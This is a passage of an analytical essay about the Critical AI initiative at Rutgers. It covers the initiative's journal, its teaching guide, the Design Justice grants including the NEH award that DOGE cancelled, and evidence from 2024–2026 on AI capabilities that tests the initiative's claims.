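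The journal owes many of its editors to the initiative's events. Of the 29 current associate editors, 18 spoke at, led or chaired an event in 2021 or 2022, among them Bender, Whittaker, Noble, Broussard and Costanza-Chock. Another, Lee Vinsel, wrote a post about one of the workshops. Although the list may have changed since 2023, the lectures and workshops clearly brought together people whom Goodlad could ask to help run a journal. At least six of the 29 are computer scientists or computational linguists, including Bender, Stone, Deborah Raji and Arvind Narayanan, so technical submissions can go to people able to judge them. The editor-in-chief and the four editors of special series all come from the humanities.

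The initiative's blog publishes some articles early and brings them to a wider audience. Before the second volume appeared, it ran a "sneak preview" of Conrad's *A Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights for Education*, a subject of immediate interest to teachers who could not wait for an academic publishing schedule. The journal also promotes work on social media, where in February 2026 it introduced "Unmaking AI", a framework by Luke Munn and colleagues for evaluating image generators. The framework looks past surface-level measures of bias to concentrate on matters such as business arrangements and training data, which suggests that the "unboxing" argument of 2020 still had followers.

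These free previews matter because the journal isn't always free to read. University College Dublin's page describes the first volume as open access, but a subscription now costs $30, and Critical AI @ Rutgers has advertised issue 4.1 with a "limited free access period" and asked readers to encourage their libraries to subscribe. Community organisers and schoolteachers, whom the editors also want to reach, are less likely than university scholars to have access through a library.

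### The special issue on language models

The journal's next special issue returned to the subject of the first workshop meeting. Stone, who had led that discussion of "Stochastic Parrots" with Bode, joined Goodlad to edit and introduce two collections on large language models, generative AI and the rise of chatbots, published in April and October 2024. Because they shared the editing, their collaboration was more equal than the kind Goodlad had objected to in the grant application.

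They subtitled the issue "Beyond Chatbot-K", where K apparently stands for any version number. Goodlad told University of California Press in 2026 that technology companies "mythologize version numbers to create an aura of inexorable progress". She and Stone had expected OpenAI to release GPT-5 soon after the issue appeared, and Goodlad considered the eventual launch one of the company's least impressive.

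Goodlad also said that there was "hardly a sentence" in the special issue that she would not still stand behind. This is easier to accept for the arguments about who owns training data, who labels it and who profits, because a better model does not make them outdated. Claims about what models cannot do have to be checked again with each new model, and models have improved greatly since 2024, especially at reasoning and programming. Goodlad herself mentioned a coding tool from Anthropic that is changing how software developers are likely to work. The subtitle rightly implies that a higher version number does not prove progress, though it is not evidence against progress either.

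### The other "Critical AI" of 2023

The journal is separate from the similarly named *Critical AI: A Field in Formation*, a special issue of *American Literature* that Duke also published, in June 2023, four months before "Data Worlds". Rita Raley of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Jennifer Rhee of Virginia Commonwealth University edited the special issue. None of its nineteen contributors appears in the programme of the Rutgers and ANU workshops. In an editorial on the future of critical AI studies, McKelvey et al. (2024) cite Raley and Rhee's work separately from Bode and Goodlad's.

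The two projects have much in common. Raley and Rhee began their introduction with *Myriad (Tulips)*, an installation by the artist Anna Ridler made up of thousands of photographs of tulips with handwritten labels. Ridler took the pictures over three months and then used them to train a program to generate images of tulips that never existed. By exhibiting the dataset as an artwork, she drew attention to labour and choices that are not visible in a finished image. Bode had made a similar point about newspaper archives, and Ridler's installation would have fitted easily into "Data Worlds".

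Raley and Rhee and the Rutgers journal's editors differ more over what a critic needs to know. Raley and Rhee wanted critics to work close to "the thing itself" and to acquire technical literacy, down to function calls and code repositories, along with knowledge of AI's history and its place in the economy. The journal's editors put more weight on making specialists write for outsiders. A field could use both approaches, but the first requires extra work from critics and the second from specialists.

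Raley and Rhee also proposed interpretability as a natural subject for literary scholars, whose work is interpretation. The shared word may mislead, because engineers who interpret a model usually want to know which parts of it caused an output, while a critic who interprets a poem asks what it means. Raley and Rhee recognised this difference and called for work to bring the two senses together.

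The groups later overlapped. Raley is now on the Rutgers journal's advisory board. Critical AI's *Events* (2021), which the initiative has kept updating, lists Luke Stark, a contributor to the *American Literature* issue, as a speaker in September 2024.

### What became of the plans

The special issue, the firmest of the publication promises, appeared under a new title. Much less is known about the other plans. The table also includes the public archive, which Goodlad had promised in the application.

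| Planned output | Did it appear? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan, August 2022 | Unknown | No known public copy |
| Peer-reviewed special issue | Yes, as "Data Worlds" in October 2023 | Notices from Rutgers University and City Tech |
| Archive of recordings and blog posts | Yes, with one broken video link | Event archive of Critical AI |
| Joint conference (possible) | No sign of one | Other events, but no joint conference with ANU, in the listings of Critical AI for autumn 2024 to autumn 2025 |
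| Joint courses (possible) | Unknown | No known announcement |
| White paper (possible) | No sign of one | Journal, blog and grants, but no white paper, in the summary by the Center for Cultural Analysis |

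## Teaching, grants and public argument since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Goodlad and Bode were preparing "Data Worlds". The evening before, the initiative had held an online research lecture on language models by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising them. Marcus asked whether models such as GPT-3 were an adequate basis for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) and, if not, what would be better. Two weeks after the release, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria gave a research talk on language technology for African languages, which leading models, built mainly around English, tend to neglect.

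The next event, on 16 February 2023, was about writing. Critical AI presented it as a response to ChatGPT and its ban in New York City schools. Two of the four speakers had ties to the AI industry. Sam Bowman of New York University was then a visiting researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Nasrin Mostafazadeh had co-founded the AI company Verneek. The others, Kyle Booten and Liz Losh, came from English and rhetoric. The event came closer than most of the 2021–22 workshops to the meeting of technologists and humanists that Goodlad had promised in her first grant application.

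By the autumn of 2023 the initiative was addressing a wider public. On 6 October it held "Critical AI Literacy in a Time of Chatbots", with Kathryn Conrad of the University of Kansas, for "educators, writers, and citizens". Nicholas Provenzano, who ran a school's makerspace, spoke alongside university writing teachers. The poet Evie Shockley helped interview Brian Merchant, a *Los Angeles Times* columnist who had written a book about the Luddites. Stone represented computer science. No speaker came from an AI company, which is understandable at an event meant to help teachers see past the industry's marketing, but it meant that they didn't hear from anyone building the next models.

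Research events continued, including a panel on Victorian statistics in April 2023, but most of the later programme was for people who had to deal with chatbots at work. It included a symposium on research and libraries in September 2024 and workshops for teachers in August 2024, January 2025 and autumn 2025.

### A guide for teachers

*Teaching Critical AI Literacies* (Goodlad and Stoerger, 2023), the initiative's practical guide for instructors, began as a short draft. Goodlad and Stoerger worked with a Rutgers advisory council on AI and the university's teaching assessment office to prepare instructors for discussions with students. Emily Bender advised on an early version, and many others have since added to the guide. Sabrina Burns, an English student in the class of 2025, was its managing editor in 2024–25.

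The initiative uses "critical AI literacy" to mean knowing how AI systems work, who makes them and what they cost, well enough to judge when to use them. The guide divides it into five abilities. Students should be able to tell existing systems from science fiction, explain how generative AI works, separate hype from information, and distinguish a chatbot from a search engine. They should also recognise the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, which is the tendency to think a program has a mind because it holds a conversation.

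The guide recommends that teachers set their own chatbot policies based on what each course is meant to teach. If a humanities course depends on students doing their own writing, the teacher may forbid chatbots for essays and explain why. The same teacher may also ask students to search for sources with a chatbot, then with a search engine, a library database or Wikipedia, and compare the results. A programming teacher might forbid chatbots in an introductory course and allow them in an advanced one. Students who do not want to give their data to an AI company may ask for a different assignment.

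The comparison exercise is the best thing in the guide, because it will still work when the models change. If chatbots become better at finding sources, students will discover that for themselves. The long list of harms is more one-sided. Goodlad, Stoerger and their co-authors accept that systems trained on good data, with help from experts and communities, can be valuable in particular fields. But they also write that no teacher or student can "neutralize AI's pervasive harms". Goodlad has said that "critical" need not mean negative, yet a student relying only on this guide would find it hard to reach a favourable conclusion about chatbots.

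The latest known edition is for autumn 2025. By July 2026, Critical AI @ Rutgers was working on another for the new academic year. The editors regularly update the classroom examples. They have paired an exercise on a 2024 Google advertisement, in which a father asks a chatbot to help with his daughter's fan letter, with one about Meta's advertisements. They update older claims less thoroughly. The 2025 edition repeats an estimate that a chatbot query uses ten times as much energy as a web search. In August 2025, Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, less than the 0.3 watt-hours it had reported for a web search in 2009.

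Anyone can download a student version, *Critical AI Literacies: A Guide for Students*. The main guide recommends it as an icebreaker and suggests handing it out when a class discusses its AI policy.

### Design Justice AI

In February 2023, two months after Marivate's lecture, the initiative announced plans for an institute at his university, the University of Pretoria. According to UConn Today's *Design Justice AI Initiative Encourages International Collaboration on Emerging Questions*, the Mellon Foundation gave $250,000 for the project. Goodlad led it with partners at Pretoria, the Australian National University in Canberra and the University of Connecticut. The Connecticut team included Yohei Igarashi, who had spoken at the group's "DH Futures" event in January 2020.

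The project was to fund up to twenty scholars to study how generative AI could be made inclusive and useful, without rejecting it outright. Michael Lynch, the philosopher who directed Connecticut's humanities institute, wanted to find out "how we can actually use this technology" in a way that reflects people's better selves. His aim was more hopeful than most of the teaching guide.

Design justice requires a community to lead the design, and working on African languages also made it easier to decide which one. A language's speakers are much easier to identify than everyone a general chatbot affects, and they can judge whether a system handles their language well.

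The institute met in Pretoria for two weeks in July 2024, and recordings are online. A follow-up took place at Rutgers on 8 May 2025. Marivate returned to discuss with Happy Buzaaba of Princeton how to adapt large language models to African languages that have little digital text. In another panel, on the subject of Bender's 2022 talk, the anthropologist Webb Keane joined Goodlad and Stone to propose better ways of testing machine intelligence, drawing on anthropology and comparative literature.

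The next day the initiative held the DiscoTECH, a free public fair in the university's art museum. The organisers advertised "a high-tech science fair but with music and art" and invited families. The artist Molly Crabapple gave the main lecture, and student fellows showed their research. A fair can inform people about a technology, but under design justice the public is also supposed to help decide what gets built. One of Stone's projects comes closer to that. Rutgers Computer Science's *CS Professor Matthew Stone Awarded Funding for Community-Led Language Technology for NJ* describes a planned workshop where computer scientists and community members would together set research questions about tools such as speech recognition and machine translation. Goodlad is one of the project's collaborators.

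### The cancelled grant

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) also awarded the initiative $250,000 for a separate project called Design Justice Labs. The Institute for the Study of Global Racial Justice, a Rutgers centre, describes the project's purpose as a shared digital infrastructure for teaching and research on generative AI that is centred on students and communities. UCHRI's profile *Lauren Goodlad* says that DOGE, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, cancelled an NEH grant of hers in April 2025, and a court exhibit in the American Historical Association's *NEH Grants* (2026) identifies it as the Design Justice Labs grant.

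The award was to run from October 2023 to September 2026. According to the exhibit, a list dated 1 April 2025 of grants to cancel, the NEH had paid out none of the money. Universities often spend first and claim the cost back later, so Rutgers may have done some of the work by then.

According to the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* (2026), a DOGE employee, Justin Fox, submitted descriptions of 1,162 grants to ChatGPT and asked it to say in under 120 characters whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It is not clear whether these included the cancelled Rutgers grant, which was for a project about teaching people to be careful with chatbots.

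The association and two other scholarly bodies sued. On 7 May 2026 a federal judge ruled that the termination of more than 1,400 grants was unlawful and "without legal effect". ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reported that the judge found DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics. By 30 June the agency was offering to restore the grants, according to Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026). It is unknown whether Rutgers has received any of its $250,000. The original term ended on 30 September 2026, so a restored grant would need an extension to pay for the full project.

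Design Justice Labs survived in some form and is now a web platform with free, peer-reviewed resources for teachers and students. It provides at least part of the digital repository of findings and research templates that the NEH was paying for. Rutgers University's *Funded Incubator Projects* describes it as "NEH- and Mellon-funded", so it also had money from Mellon.

Goodlad also works on a National Science Foundation planning grant that Stone leads. According to Research with Rutgers' *ReDDDoT Phase 1 Planning Grant*, the team will ask writing teachers and students what they need from AI tools, then take the answers to design labs with AI researchers. Within the university, the initiative has added a third affiliation, with the Rutgers Artificial Intelligence and Data Science (RAD) Collaboratory. The Collaboratory lists Design Justice Labs among Goodlad's projects, and its website includes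 the chancellor's award programme that supported the student fellows at the fair. It is unclear how much money comes with the affiliation. In the second half of 2026, the initiative still had its journal, its guide and its place at CCA, but its largest federal grant was in doubt.

### Weaknesses of the field

In a December 2024 survey, written before the cancellations, Leonard offered advice to critical AI projects across the United States. Leonard thought that they left too little trace online, kept disciplines apart in their publications, depended on the excitement they criticised, and wrote too vaguely about technology. Leonard did not direct these criticisms at Rutgers in particular, but readers can use the initiative's archive to check whether they apply there.

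The initiative keeps good public records, though they have gaps. It has posted video of the October 2023 symposium, the Pretoria institute and every session of the September 2024 symposium. But in October 2025 its events page still listed a blog post on Marcus's lecture as "coming soon", almost three years after the event. Leonard also found important parts of the initiative's blog site offline while writing the survey. The archive is spread across a blog, YouTube, Google Docs and a file-sharing service, so parts of it could easily be lost, and no library or repository is known to hold a full copy.

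Rutgers researchers from different disciplines collaborate on more than publications. Goodlad and Stone have shared panels, grants and an editorial job. But Stone's name comes up so often that much of the technical side of the collaboration seems to depend on one computer scientist. Several of the joint projects are still only plans and have no published results.

Leonard's point about excitement is harder to assess. Each of the two grants that followed ChatGPT's release was ten times as large as the NEH grant for the 2021–22 workshops. ChatGPT probably did not prompt the Mellon grant, because the initiative announced it only eleven weeks after the release, and applications take longer than that. Interest in AI was already growing. Leonard feared that funding would end with the boom, but the initiative lost its later NEH grant during the boom, for political reasons. Michigan Public (2025)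 reported that the University of Richmond's Center for Liberal Arts and AI, one of five new centres in Leonard's survey, lost its $491,863 NEH grant at the same time. Both projects had some other funding, but each had counted on a large NEH grant, and losing it proved a more immediate danger than the end of the boom.

To avoid vagueness, Leonard suggests writing "transformer-based language models are" instead of "AI is". The teaching guide mostly meets this standard. It explains that training adjusts numerical weights, and it distinguishes generative AI from other machine learning. But it wrongly calls the "generative pretrained transformer" a software architecture. Only "transformer" names the architecture, while "generative" and "pretrained" describe what a model does and how developers train it. This error would not badly mislead students, but a guide to technical literacy should get it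 right.

### What the models can do

More seriously, the initiative has often underestimated AI. In the NEH application of late 2020, Goodlad denied that there had been appreciable progress towards artificial general intelligence. The 2021 workshop programme also expressed scepticism about building future AI on large language models. In August 2026 Goodlad stood by almost every sentence of the journal's 2024 special issue on these models.

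The more confident of these judgements are now out of date, whatever general intelligence turns out to require. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) how an OpenAI model had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard questions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. AI has progressed just as fast at paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% for one of its models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

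Some claims in the teaching guide were already too strong when the 2025 edition appeared, including the claim that there is "no evidence" that generative AI makes workers more productive. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond had found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour.

The guide also explains that the language models behind chatbots do not work by searching the web. That is true of the models themselves, but many chatbots now run searches and link to what they find. The guide's example is a 2024 Google summary that called Barack Obama a Muslim president, an error the guide attributes to conspiracy theories in the training data. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the Associated Press at the time that the summary had cited a chapter in an academic book, which discussed the false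 theory without endorsing it. Google's system had misrepresented its source. Students need to know about this kind of error, and advice to prefer sources with citations will not protect them from it.

Other parts of the initiative's case have held up well. Bender argued at the 2022 workshop that a high benchmark score does not establish general ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. The two models in the title were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index but 17 points apart on the real work. Bender's warning applies exactly to this gap, which is a reason to test models better but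 does not support the view that they are weak.

The argument about understanding is harder to settle with a test. The 2025 guide still calls language models "stochastic parrots", and someone who agrees can consistently accept the new proof while holding that finding it required no understanding. But in 2021 the parrot comparison also suggested what models would be unable to do, and teachers could use it to predict where they would fail. If a language model can prove the Unique Games Conjecture, the comparison no longer helps teachers make those predictions.

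Scores have even less bearing on whether companies should train models on people's work without consent or payment, or on how they treat the workers who label data and screen disturbing material. Better performance does not justify bad conduct, but it does make these questions more important. When agents could complete one freelance project in forty, using freelancers' work as training data was mostly a matter of fairness and copyright. Now that they can complete two in five, it may also determine whether freelancers can still earn a living. The concentration of power, another of the guide's concerns, has also become more pressing because a few companies own the systems that can now do this work.
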